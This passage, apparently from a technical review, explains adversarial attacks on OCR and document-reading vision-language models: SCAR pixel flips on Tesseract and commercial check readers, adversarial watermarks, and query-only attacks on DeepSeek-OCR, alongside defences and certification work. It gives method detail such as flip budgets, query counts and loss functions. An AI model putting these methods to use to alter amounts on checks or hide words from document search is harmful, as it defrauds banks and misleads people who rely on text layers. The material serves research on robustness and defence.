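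The second row shows no gain. Changing a black pixel just enough to reach the cut-off adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the squared L2 distance. An L2 distance of 1.5 is 2.25 when squared, which is enough to change nine pixels this way, and binarisation then turns each half-change into a full flip. When attackers could change pixels by any amount, binarisation raised the median number of pixels they needed to change only from 9 to 11. Against the network with adversarial training they needed just 4, fewer than against the ordinary one, so training against faint changes had left it more exposed to a few large ones.

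Binarisation can also remove details that people can see. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes pairs of images that people label as different digits but become identical once binarised. A word in pale grey ink could presumably disappear from a document's text layer in the same way, even though people can still read it on the page.

### Choosing which pixels to flip

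Song and Shmatikov's search, which changes every pixel slightly, doesn't work on a black-and-white image because binarisation undoes each small change. Changes large enough to survive would flip many pixels at once and leave the image visibly dirty.

The attacker has to pick a small set of pixels to change. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, as Deng, He and colleagues (2026) note in *FocusBranch*. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 77 years.

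Balkanski and colleagues' algorithm, SCAR (Shaded Combinatorial Attack on Recognition systems), takes one pixel at a time. Let $F(x')_y$ be the model's confidence that the current image $x'$ shows the true text $y$, and let $x' + e_p$ be the same image with pixel $p$ flipped. The gain from flipping $p$ is

$$g_p = F(x')_y - F(x' + e_p)_y$$

If the model's confidence in "race" is 0.90 and flipping one pixel lowers it to 0.65, the gain is 0.25. The simplest version of the algorithm, Vanilla-SCAR, is greedy, like Song and Shmatikov's procedure for choosing words. It tries every pixel, flips the one with the largest gain, and repeats this on the new image until the model's answer changes or it reaches a limit on flips. For five flips in an MNIST digit, this takes about 3,900 queries, compared with 2.4 trillion for trying every set of five pixels.

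The full SCAR algorithm addresses two drawbacks of Vanilla-SCAR. The first is that Vanilla-SCAR may put a black dot in the middle of blank paper, where a reader would notice it. SCAR therefore considers flipping only pixels on the edge of a stroke, meaning white pixels with at least one black pixel among their eight neighbours, or black pixels with at least one white one. A flip there looks like a slightly rough edge. This requires somewhat more flips, but they are much harder to see.

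Changing only pixels at the edges of letters may also defeat despeckling, a common cleaning step in document processing. Despeckling generally looks for small isolated marks, and a pixel attached to a letter isn't isolated. Graese and colleagues had accepted that binarisation alone might not remove noise made of whole pixels, but they expected despeckling to remove most of it. Balkanski and colleagues did not report testing whether their edge pixels survive despeckling.

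The other drawback is the number of queries, which take time and, on a paid service, cost money. Pixels close together tend to have similar gains, and a pixel with a large gain in one round tends to have a large gain in the next. To save queries, SCAR therefore starts each round by testing the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and the pixels that had large gains earlier. If any of them has a gain of at least 0.1, it flips the best one without testing the other edge pixels. Otherwise it tests every edge pixel and flips the best, however small the gain.

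The limit on pixel flips was a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. A four-letter word with 200 black pixels averages 50 per character, so its limit would be 10 flips.

These attacks require black-box access with confidence scores. The attacker has to see small changes in confidence, such as a drop from 0.90 to 0.88, because early pixel flips usually leave the answer unchanged.

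### One dot in a four-letter word

Balkanski and colleagues tested their attack on printed words using Tesseract 4.1.1, a finished release of the line-reading version. Song and Shmatikov had attacked an alpha release of the same version. Balkanski and colleagues rendered four-letter English words in black 15-point Arial on white. Tesseract correctly read 96.5 per cent of 1,000 random words, and they chose 100 of the correctly read words to attack.

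An attack counted as successful only if Tesseract output another word in the English dictionary. If "one" came out as "oe" or ":one", or if Tesseract rejected the image, the attack counted as a failure. By this standard, flipping one pixel was enough for around half of the words. The full list of results for SCAR, which allowed more flips, shows 76 words changed and 24 unchanged.

Many of the new words would pass unnoticed in a text layer. "Race" became "rate", "hail" became "fail", "cape" became "tape" and "show" became "how". "Yarn" became "yam", so even a system that never cuts the line into letters can make the old confusion between "rn" and "m". The dictionary evidently included abbreviations, since the list also has "tell" turning into "tel" and "aged" into "ed".

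A random speck of dirt would rarely cause a misreading, because the dot has to be in the right place. The attacker finds that place by querying the model. On "idle", which took five flips to become "die", most single-pixel flips made Tesseract more confident of the right answer. An older method called SimBA, which picks pixels at random and keeps any flip that lowers the confidence, was ineffective for this reason.

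Balkanski and colleagues suggest that 24 words didn't change because of the dictionary rule. Any wrong digit is still a digit, but most strings of four letters aren't words, so the nearest other word may be several edits away. Their list partly supports this. Of the 76 words that changed, 57 became a word one edit away and 19 became a word two edits away.

But SCAR also failed on "dare", "game" and "rage", although "care", "came" and "page" are each one edit away. The nearby word probably has to look similar too. Turning a "d" into a "c" means erasing its stem, which probably contains more than a fifth of the ink in an average letter. The search method also matters. Pointwise, an attack from Schott and colleagues, scatters black and white specks until the model fails, then removes as many as it can. It had the highest success rate on Tesseract, so it must have changed some words that SCAR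 could not.

Someone who only wants to hide a word from an exact search doesn't need to meet the dictionary rule, so more than 76 of the 100 words might have been open to this attack.

The single-pixel result also depends on the size of the text. If "size 15" means a height of 15 pixels, as it does in common image libraries, the letters were far smaller than in a normal scan. Ten-point type scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 42 pixels high, so a dot covering the same part of a letter would be about eight pixels. The words also stood alone on a clean background. In a full line, Tesseract's network could use the neighbouring words, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would make the attack harder.

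### Reading the same amount twice

A check shows its amount once in figures and once in words. Check-reading software uses a separate model for each, and flags the check if their readings differ or if either model has low confidence. An attacker therefore has to make both models output the same wrong amount with high confidence.

Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply check-reading systems to major US banks. The software reported confidence scores, so they could use SCAR. They first had to find a wrong amount to which both models gave some confidence. This was difficult because, on a clean check, the models often gave the true amount a confidence of nearly 100 per cent. They then ran a targeted version of SCAR on each part of the image. In one example, both models read a check for $401 as $701 with a confidence of at least 80 per cent.

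The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 checks, or 17.1 per cent. In about three-quarters of these, both models assigned the wrong amount at least 50 per cent confidence. (The paper reports 76.5 per cent, which isn't a whole number of checks out of 19.) These high-confidence cases took the following average effort on images about 1,000 pixels wide.

| Part of the check | Pixels flipped | Queries |
|---|---|---|
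| Amount in figures | 11.77 | 1,615 |
| Amount in words | 14.85 | 8,757 |

The attack was much more reliable without a second reading. Balkanski and colleagues trained their own network, using CTC, to read handwritten amounts in figures from a Uruguayan bank's checks, and SCAR's success rate against it was close to 100 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the commercial models may be better, but the query counts also suggest that the second reading made the attack harder. That reading, of the amount in words, took more than five times as many queries as the amount in figures. The averages leave out the queries used on the 92 checks where the attack failed.

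This protection works because the amount appears on the check in both digits and words, and the two are read independently. A dot that turns a 4 into a 7 does not change the word "four". Running two OCR programs on a single printed word gives less protection because both receive the same dot, even if one of them converts the page to black and white. The second program might still read the word correctly, since dots chosen to fool one model may not fool another, but Balkanski and colleagues report no test of this.

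Some other documents repeat information in a similar way. The lines of an invoice have to add up to its total, and a date may come with a day of the week. The landlord's letter doesn't repeat "increase" in this way.

### A classifier that withstands 166 flips

Could an attack be guaranteed to work within a few flips? Balkanski and colleagues proved that it could not, because some classifiers resist. For images of $d$ black or white pixels and $m$ classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any

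$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d \log m}}{2}$$

pixel flips, where the logarithm is natural. For an MNIST-sized image, $d$ is 784 and $m$ is 10. The first term is 196 and the second about 30, which leaves about 166 pixels, or 21 per cent of the image.

The proof starts with ten random patterns of black and white pixels, one for each class. The classifier assigns an image to whichever pattern it matches in the most pixels. Two random patterns differ in about half their pixels, or 392. Some pairs are closer, but a probability argument shows that ten patterns exist in which every pair differs in more than about 332. If an image is identical to one pattern, an attacker has to flip more than half of the pixels where that pattern differs from another, or more than about 166, to make the image match the other pattern better. Error-correcting codes rely on the same idea, keeping valid messages so far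 apart that a few wrong bits can't turn one into another.

Real digits are much closer together. Balkanski and colleagues trained a network on binarised MNIST digits that classified 99 per cent of them correctly, but Vanilla-SCAR changed the network's output on 80 per cent of the attacked images by flipping at most 7 pixels.

These two results don't conflict, because the theorem guarantees very little about useful classifiers. It guarantees only one image per class that withstands 166 flips, and that image is a random pattern resembling television static. The theorem also holds for classifiers that can't recognise any handwritten digits. A second theorem covers random images instead of the most robust one, and its guarantee is much weaker. It describes a two-class classifier that essentially checks whether more than half of the pixels are white. A random image in either class withstands $\sqrt{d}/8$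 flips on average, which is 3.5 for 784 pixels.

### Later attacks and defences

Since 2020, researchers have improved both the attack and the defences, mostly using image classifiers. Bayram and Barner (2022), in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, tested another method for binary images on two data sets and three classification networks. Sparse-RS, a random search by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), also relies on confidence scores. In their tests on MNIST and two collections of photographs, it outperformed every earlier attack that changes only a few pixels, including those with white-box access. *XSPA* (2026) changes only pixels along two diagonal lines and disrupts current vision-language models when they classify images, write captions or answer questions, but the paper did not test the models on reading text.

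As a defence, Schott and colleagues had built a classifier that learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. With binarised input, fooling it took a median of 36 changed pixels, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. But it needs a separate model for every class and a slow search for every image. They said the simple version would not scale efficiently to more classes, so it would not suit OCR.

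A stronger kind of defence proves that no attack of a given size exists. This is hard for changes to a few pixels, partly because the permitted images don't form a convex set. If one image changes pixel A and another changes pixel B, the image halfway between them changes both, which may exceed the limit. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) calculated tighter bounds despite this and made the best existing method about three times as fast on its hardest cases.

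Deng and colleagues went further in November 2026 with a program that tries to prove that changing any five pixels of an image, to any shade, cannot alter the network's answer. It succeeded in 641 of 740 cases, or 86.6 per cent, while the best earlier method succeeded in 375. The 740 cases exclude images for which they already knew of a successful attack. For one network, they set aside 27 of the 94 correctly classified images because altering five pixels or fewer changed the network's answer, and then proved all 67 that remained. Each image had only 784 pixels, whereas a letter-sized page scanned at 300 dots per inch has over eight million, and none of the networks could read a line of text.

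None of these later works repeats the 2020 word test on a current OCR system. The closest is *AIRRI* (2026), in which Salaun, Ayon and colleagues tried to make teaching materials unreadable to software. They ran three black-box attacks, which use only the OCR system's output text, on Tesseract, EasyOCR and GOT-OCR2, a generative OCR model. All three attacks made recognition worse, but they spread their changes across the image instead of flipping a few chosen pixels.

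SCAR follows confidence scores, so it could not run on a service that returns only text. Sun and colleagues had only text output when they attacked DeepSeek-OCR with faint changes across whole pages, and none of the nine pages in their untargeted test met their threshold for success. This work did not test whether a single well-placed dot can still change a word in a current OCR system.

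## Marks that look like watermarks: attacks from 2020 to 2026

A few flipped pixels can make text recognition misread a short word as a similar one. Bigger changes take more ink, and most of a printed page is white, so readers notice any speck. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (Chen and Xu, 2020) puts the changes inside a watermark, a faint word printed across the text, like the "confidential" or "draft" on many office documents, which people are used to and ignore.

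### Keeping the changes inside a watermark

The attacker first chooses the shape and position of the watermark and records them as a mask $\Omega$, which is 1 for every pixel inside the watermark and 0 for every other pixel. The attack then searches for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(f(x'), t') \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le 0.2 \;\text{ and }\; (1 - \Omega) \odot (x' - x) = 0$$

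The CTC loss for the wrong text $t'$ has the same role as in Song and Shmatikov's attack. The first condition limits each pixel's change to at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so blank paper can turn light grey but no darker. The second condition keeps every pixel outside the watermark unchanged, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

The search runs for up to 1,000 steps, stopping as soon as the network outputs the wrong text. At each step, the program works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would lower the loss, combines this with the directions from earlier steps so that the search doesn't get stuck, and slightly adjusts the pixels inside the mask.

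This basic version left patchy marks that did not look much like a watermark. Chen and Xu therefore tried starting from a complete grey watermark, and also tried letting pixels get darker but not lighter. In another version, the changes followed the edges of the letters and looked like a printing defect.

They attacked a Chinese OCR network that combines DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, with CTC. The network's data set contains 3.64 million images and 5,989 different characters, and the network read 98.3 per cent of the validation images correctly. For the test, they picked pairs of characters with similar shapes and opposite meanings, and found 158 newspaper sentences that stayed grammatical after the swap. In one example, replacing 左 (left) with 右 (right) turns "drive on the left" into "drive on the right".

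To change a single character in the output, the attacker may also have to alter the characters around it in the image, because the network uses them as context and they can still lead it to the original reading. A watermark that crosses several characters leaves room for these extra changes.

The table gives the share of the 158 images that each network misread. Chen and Xu made all the images using DenseNet and then gave them to Tesseract unchanged.

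| Where the changes are | DenseNet: planned text | Tesseract: planned text | Tesseract: any wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 92.4% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside a watermark | 60.8% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Inside a watermark, darkening only | 52.5% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| Inside a watermark that starts out grey | 55.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Along the edges of letters | 87.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |

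The watermark makes the attack less successful, partly, Chen and Xu suggest, because it was always placed in the centre of the image. The attack transfers only partly to Tesseract. At best, about a fifth of the images produced the planned text, but most produced some error. An ordinary watermark with no adversarial changes made Tesseract misread only 17.1 per cent of images, so the changes did matter. Chen and Xu could not tell whether the changes fooled Tesseract in the same way as the first network or whether Tesseract simply handles noise badly. The attack on Tesseract is too unreliable to plant a chosen word, but it could be enough to hide one from an exact search.

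Chen and Xu also altered a page from a Chinese company's 2018 annual report. The OCR software read the revenue from alcoholic drinks as 816 million yuan instead of about 316 million, and the revenue from trading as 981 million instead of 281 million. The total stayed at about 706 million, less than either altered figure, so a program that checked the sums would have caught this attack.

### FAWA: putting the watermark in the right place

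*FAWA* (Fast Adversarial Watermark Attack; Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) automated the placement of the watermark. The program first attacks the clean image with no mask and maps the pixels that change. It then removes small specks from the map and finds the largest remaining patch, which lies over the letters to be changed. It covers this patch with a grey watermark and attacks the watermarked image, changing only pixels inside the watermark.

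They tested this on Calamari-OCR, an open-source program that reads a line at a time, using text from film reviews in five fonts. The letter-level attacks made one edit to produce another valid word, such as "here" to "there". The word-level attacks replaced a whole word with a random one of the same length, such as "tennis" to "amazon". All of them succeeded, but so did the same attacks without a watermark. What the watermark reduced was the effort:

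| Attack | Reduction in changes to pixels | Reduction in search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-level | 60% | 78% |
| Word-level | 56% | 50% |

The reduction in changes does not count the watermark itself. Change is measured as the mean squared difference per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 255. A grey watermark as dark as the one used would add about 66 even if it covered just 1 per cent of the image, yet every value reported for a watermarked word in these letter-level and word-level tests is below 45. A reader therefore sees more ink than on a page attacked without a watermark, although the ink forms a familiar shape.

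Lower contrast is part of the reason these attacks need less change to the image. Turning "parts" into "ports" took 72 per cent less change on a plain grey background than on white. Even an ordinary watermark caused many errors in Calamari, which had read every clean image correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 53 and 77 per cent in four of the fonts and to 6.6 per cent in Courier, which has thin strokes. Someone who only wanted to hide words from search could often have done so with an ordinary watermark, without knowing anything about the model.

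Deleting a letter took the least change. Chen and colleagues explain that the network tends to classify a blurred letter as the CTC blank, which is left out of the final text. They also moved the watermark about 10 pixels to the right, so it no longer touched the target letter. The attack could still work through the neighbouring letters, but it took 18 times as much change and succeeded less than half the time in every font except Courier.

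To make the text easier to read, they could also colour the watermark. Many OCR programs convert colour to grey before recognition, using a formula such as

$$\text{grey} = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

For a grey value of 174, the attacker can set red to 255 and blue to 0, which makes green about 166. The watermark is then orange and contrasts well with black text, but the OCR program still gets the same grey. In one film review, coloured watermarks changed "funniest" to "scariest" and "best" to "worst" in the OCR output.

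The method can also correct the recognition errors that a watermark causes. When Chen and colleagues set the correct text as the target, Calamari's accuracy on watermarked words returned to 100 per cent after an average of one to five steps. An organisation could use this to print "urgent" across a document without causing errors in its text layer, at least for a model whose parameters it has.

### Ordinary watermarks and newer document models

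Vision-language models, which can answer questions about a page image, also make more mistakes when the page has an ordinary watermark. In *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added half-transparent black marks to 100 images of text, charts and tables and asked four models multiple-choice questions about them. The largest drop in accuracy was 36 per cent (for example, from 50 correct answers to 32), for InternVL2.5 on charts with copies of the mark in five places on the page. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by only 0 to 8 per cent.

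Covering the text explains only part of the loss in accuracy. The word "MARK" lowered accuracy by 14 per cent on average, while a plain rectangle in the same place lowered it by 9 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning that the word adds to the page, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the symbols "###" lowered accuracy nearly as much as the word.

Watermarks can be a serious problem even for better models. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a carefully adjusted watermark could make Qwen2.5-VL, which was steady against other watermarks, get almost every answer wrong.

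### The word "confidential", repeated across the page

Han and colleagues print "confidential" diagonally across the page many times, covering about 8 per cent of it, and adjust only the pixels inside the watermark's letters. A vision-language model turns patches of the page into vectors called visual tokens, which its language model uses to answer questions. The researchers try to make these tokens as different as possible from those of the clean page, so that the model gets any question about the page wrong rather than giving a particular wrong answer.

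The simplest way is to lower the average similarity between the clean and attacked tokens. But the average can be low even if a small region, such as a caption, is intact. Han and colleagues therefore divide the tokens into $R$ groups, calculate the average similarity $s_r$ in each, counting negative values as zero, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{10} \ln\left(\frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} e^{10 s_r}\right)$$

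Suppose 900 tokens have a similarity of 0.05 and the 100 tokens of a caption have a similarity of 0.8. The plain average is 0.125. If the two sets are separate groups, the formula gives 0.73, so the search concentrates on the caption. On Qwen2.5-VL, this raised the attack's success rate from 87.6 to 96.8 per cent.

The attacker needs white-box access to the part of the model that processes the image, but doesn't need to know the questions. Each page needs its own search. On the main set, DocVQA, which has 1,285 document pages and 5,349 questions, the search took an average of 17 minutes per page for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 minutes for InternVL2.5. Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which transcribes whole pages, using 1,651 pages from a collection introduced in *OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024).

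| Page | Qwen2.5-VL: correct answers lost | InternVL2.5: correct answers lost | MinerU2.5: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% | 0.064 |
| Random changes inside the watermark | 5.2% | 8.3% | not given |
| Adversarial changes inside the watermark | 96.8% | 71.9% | 0.839 |

The edit distance runs from 0 for a perfect transcription to 1, and was 0.055 on clean pages. Ordinary watermarks therefore harm all three models somewhat, but far less than the attack does. A language model judged which answers were wrong, but a strict comparison with the official answers gave similar results. By the strict comparison, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent on clean pages to 2.0 per cent.

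Fifteen volunteers rated all the original text as readable in about 98 per cent of the attacked images they saw, almost the same share as for images with ordinary watermarks. Neither of the 2020 papers included such a test.

MinerU2.5 failed mainly because it no longer found the text. It first works out the layout and then reads each region separately. On 200 pages, Han and colleagues gave it the attacked images with the layout from the clean ones, and the edit distance was 0.07. When they gave it the clean images with the layout from the attacked ones, the edit distance was 0.84. For 37 of the 200 pages, the layout from the attacked image had no regions. Such a page could end up with no text layer, so no text search would find it.

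Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already attacked this stage in *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, to stop people from copying paid text with OCR. They computed a faint 30-by-30-pixel pattern that can tile the background of any page without changing the letters. CRAFT, the text detector they designed it for, then found only 4 per cent of the text it had found before. EasyOCR, a free OCR program, still found 37 per cent. Two commercial services located most of the characters but made many spelling errors.

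The watermark can cause errors even when it covers little of the text. When Han and colleagues placed it almost entirely on blank parts of the page, Qwen2.5-VL still lost 99 per cent of its correct answers, but InternVL2.5 lost only 22 per cent. They suggest that the models differ because Qwen2.5-VL combines information from across the page, whereas InternVL2.5 first processes the page in separate tiles.

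The attack mostly failed to transfer between models of different designs. InternVL2.5 lost 12 per cent of its correct answers on pages made for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 9 per cent on pages with an ordinary watermark. The attack transferred much better from InternVL2.5 to a smaller version of the same model, which lost 50 per cent. All these models are small, open and from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would affect the strongest models of late 2026.

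### Removing the watermark first

Han and colleagues propose no defence, but they tested resizing. When they shrank pages so that the longer side was at most 1,280 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL lost only 17 per cent of its correct answers to the attack, while InternVL2.5 still lost 49 per cent. If they had prepared the watermark for several sizes, the losses rose to 33 and 64 per cent respectively.

Chen and Xu tried several ways of cleaning the image. Slight blurring lowered the success rate of their basic attack from 61 to about 48 per cent. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, lowered it to about 1 per cent, but it also damaged the text so much that the network misread nearly every image. The filter therefore stops an attacker from planting a chosen word but helps one who only wants to hide the original text.

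They also tried inpainting, which erases the watermark and fills the gap using the surrounding pixels. Although they gave the program the watermark's exact position, the network misread every image afterwards, and even people could no longer read the text. The watermark had overlapped the letters, so erasing it erased parts of them too. *DE-GAN* (2020), which describes itself as the first study of watermark removal in document images, treats the task as recovering the text behind the watermark. According to *A Survey on Deep learning based Document Image Enhancement* (2021), this is harder when the watermark is dense, or when it is as dark as the text or darker.

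Binarisation might work better against the 2020 attacks. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would turn Chen and Xu's basic watermark white wherever it lies on blank paper, because those pixels never fall below 0.8. Most of FAWA's grey watermark would also disappear. Changes at the grey edges of letters could survive, and neither paper reports a test. Han and colleagues allow changes of up to 0.5 to a watermark that starts at about 0.7, so its darkest parts would remain.

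If the watermark is a separate object in a digital file, software can remove it without changing the text. *Lightweight and Production-Ready PDF Visual Element Parsing* (2026) describes a program that looks for semi-transparent images in a PDF, runs OCR on them and checks the result against a list of common watermark words. In a scan, the watermark and the text are parts of one picture, so there is no separate object to remove.

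Removing marks also loses the information that genuine ones carry. *Watermark Text Pattern Spotting in Document Images* (2024) presents 65,447 samples for training and testing software that reads watermarks, on the grounds that watermarks add information to the document's text. If an archive removes a "draft" watermark from a contract before OCR, nobody can find the contract by searching for drafts, and someone who reads only the extracted text may take it for the final version. Chen and Xu point out that documents in Asian countries often have stamps that prove their authority. A filter that keeps only the red channel of a scan would remove FAWA's orange watermark from blank paper, but it would also remove a bright red seal.

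An archive can avoid most of this loss by keeping the original scan and using a cleaned copy only for OCR. It could then index the text from both versions, so a search finds the document if either reading is right. A seal with no legible words would still be missing from the index, though anyone who opened the scan would see it.

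## Models that write out a whole page: DeepSeek-OCR and others, 2025 to 2026

A line reader such as Tesseract reads one strip of the page at a time, whereas a generative OCR model takes in the whole page as visual tokens. A language model then writes out the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models make fewer errors than line readers on many difficult scans, but they can also replace an unusual word with a more likely one. Such errors are easy to miss because the text still reads naturally.

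### How earlier words affect the next one

For a page image $x$ and an output of $T$ tokens, the model calculates

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the page and everything the model has written so far. This dependence on earlier tokens gives the model's language prior, its learned patterns of which words usually follow which, much more influence on the output than it has with CTC, where the symbol chosen at one position doesn't affect the probabilities at the others.

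Suppose a fold in the landlord's letter has damaged the "c" in "increase", so the picture fits "increase" and "inorease" equally well. If the language prior makes "increase" 1,000 times as likely, the model writes the right word. Now suppose the agent typed "inorease", and the picture fits that spelling 50 times better. "Increase" is still 20 times as likely overall, so the model corrects the typing error without marking the change. If a sharper scan fitted "inorease" 5,000 times better, the model would copy it as typed. A real network doesn't keep these two ratios as separate numbers, but the example shows why corrections should be more common when the picture is poor.

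This correction helps someone searching for "increase". But if the tenant's name is Marten and the model writes "Martin", an exact search for "Marten" will miss the letter. The prior probably makes it harder for an attacker to plant nonsense words, but it offers little protection against a swap like "decrease", which fits the sentence as well as the original word.

### Measuring silent corrections

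An ordinary OCR test can't distinguish reading from guessing, because a model that guesses the likely word is usually right. Researchers therefore change the text before making the page image, and score the model's output against the changed text. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) does this with editions of Ancient Greek. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) uses 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5 per cent of the characters changed. In one version, look-alike letters turn "standard" into "stsndord".

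Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model designed to compress a page into only 64 to 400 visual tokens. They rendered the text of 112 English pages in several versions and ran the model in three modes, of which Tiny uses the fewest visual tokens and Base the most. The table gives average precision, their measure of how much of the text the model got right.

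| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Random letters | 20% | 42% | 62% |

Swapping letters in a tenth of the words lowered Tiny's precision by about 10 points. If precision counts whole words, a model that misread every altered word would lose about that much. Base's precision fell by only 4 points. In one example, the model read "ayreadl" as "already". In another, it read "eepetadr", a scrambled form of "repeated", as "expected".

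According to the paper's abstract, performance falls from about 90 to 20 per cent without linguistic support, but this applies only to Tiny. Random letters are also a harsh test because they differ from ordinary text in more than one way. In *MonkeyOCRv2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that their own scrambled text is unlike the training data and may affect how the model splits text into tokens.

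Liang and colleagues also tested other systems on the random letters. PaddleOCR-v5, which finds and recognises text in separate steps, dropped only from 94 to 90 per cent. Among the models that go directly from image to text, HunyuanOCR fell from 98 to 38 per cent and the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL from 99 to 57. But the larger version of MonkeyOCR, which they put in the same group, still scored 80 per cent, so not all models of this type fail this badly.

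Picture quality matters, as the example of the typing error suggests. Liu and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary and scrambled text while lowering the image resolution from 1,288 to 448. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the gap widened from 3.6 to 31.0 points.

A stronger language prior can also make a model worse at copying. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a training method that restores language ability to a small vision-language model. It reports that the resulting model failed on 11 of 50 meaningless strings, while a comparison model with a weaker prior failed on 4. The model with the stronger prior read "PEAEC" as "peace". *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) mentions a similar error on a sign, where a model read "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL". *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) also found that models could read real words in photographs but failed when meaningless ones replaced them.

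CHAOS-Bench is the test closest to the edits studied in this field. It changes one character in two or three words on each page, making those words meaningless. Liu and colleagues list the share of these words that each model copied as printed. The benchmark's creators supplied the figures for other developers' models.

| Model | Altered words copied as printed |
|---|---|
| dots.ocr | 3.0% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 6.0% |
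| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 6.3% |
| HunyuanOCR-1.5 | 14.2% |
| MonkeyOCRv2, larger version | 17.9% |

These are very low scores for models that transcribe ordinary pages almost perfectly. They don't measure how often the model restored the original word, because an omission or a different misreading also counts as a miss. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another test, GlitchText, which counts restored words separately. The distinction matters because a search for the normal spelling still finds a restored word but not an omitted one.

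### Invented names in a Uruguayan archive

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open OCR systems on 175 unaltered pages from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection produced mainly during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims. If a model accepted instructions, the researchers told it to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as illegible.

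The generative models did well by the usual measure. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median character error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.7 for DocTR, the best of the traditional systems, and 11.9 for Tesseract. But Qwen's mean was 11.2 per cent, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.2, because it failed badly on a few pages.

The instructions did not stop the models from silently correcting text. Qwen corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", so a researcher could not rely on it either to keep misspellings or to correct them. Models also changed facts by adding people to lists of names and replacing one person or country with another, often where the page was clearly legible. On a patch with no readable text, most of the models shown wrote plausible words instead of marking it illegible.

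If a model invents a name, the document appears in search results for someone it never mentions, and if it replaces a name, searches for the original name miss the document. Gardella and colleagues give examples but no counts, so their study doesn't show how common these errors are. They noticed that different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch, so comparing two models' outputs could reveal some inventions.

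*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a test for this problem, using documents such as blurred identity cards. A model must answer from the text still visible and indicate which parts are uncertain.

### An attack that uses only the output text

An attacker could try to cause such failures on purpose. Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned. They had no confidence scores, so they needed another way to tell whether a small change to the image had helped the attack.

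They compared output texts with a similarity ratio

$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts and $M$ is the number of characters in matching blocks. To find the blocks, a program takes the longest run of characters that the texts share, then looks for further matches on either side. "Increase" and "decrease" share the block "crease", with six letters, and nothing else. Their similarity is therefore 2 × 6 / 16 = 0.75, although they have opposite meanings.

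In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the loss, which is the similarity between the new output and the original. In a targeted attack, the loss is one minus the similarity to the text the attacker wants.

For a whole page, the targeted loss gives very little guidance. If the landlord's letter has 2,000 characters, changing "increase" to "decrease" leaves 1,998 unchanged. The similarity between the two versions is 0.999, so the loss starts at only 0.001. Sun and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful when the loss falls to a twentieth of its starting value, here 0.00005. A single wrong character would leave the loss at 0.0005, so the attack would succeed only if the output matched the planned text exactly.

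To decide how to change the image, the program creates a random pattern of noise, $u$, covering every pixel. It submits one copy of the page with a little of this noise added and another with the same noise subtracted. Suppose the outputs have similarities of 0.94 and 0.98 to the original text. Adding the noise did more damage, so an untargeted attack should move the image in that direction. With $q$ patterns, the estimated gradient is

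$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x' + h u_i) - L(x' - h u_i)}{2h} \, u_i$$

where $L$ is the loss and $h$ sets the strength of the noise. The program takes a step that should lower the loss, keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, and starts again with new patterns.

Each step needs $2q$ queries for the noisy copies and one to check the result, so $T$ steps need $(2q+1)T$ queries. Sun and colleagues used four patterns ($q = 4$) and 20 steps, which took 9 × 20 = 180 queries, plus one for the clean page. Testing each value separately would take about 6.3 million queries for a single step, because a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values.

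Using only four random patterns saves work but gives only a rough estimate of the best direction among millions. The estimate can also be zero, because the system rounds pixel values and saves the image as a JPEG before reading it, and both noisy copies may then produce the same text.

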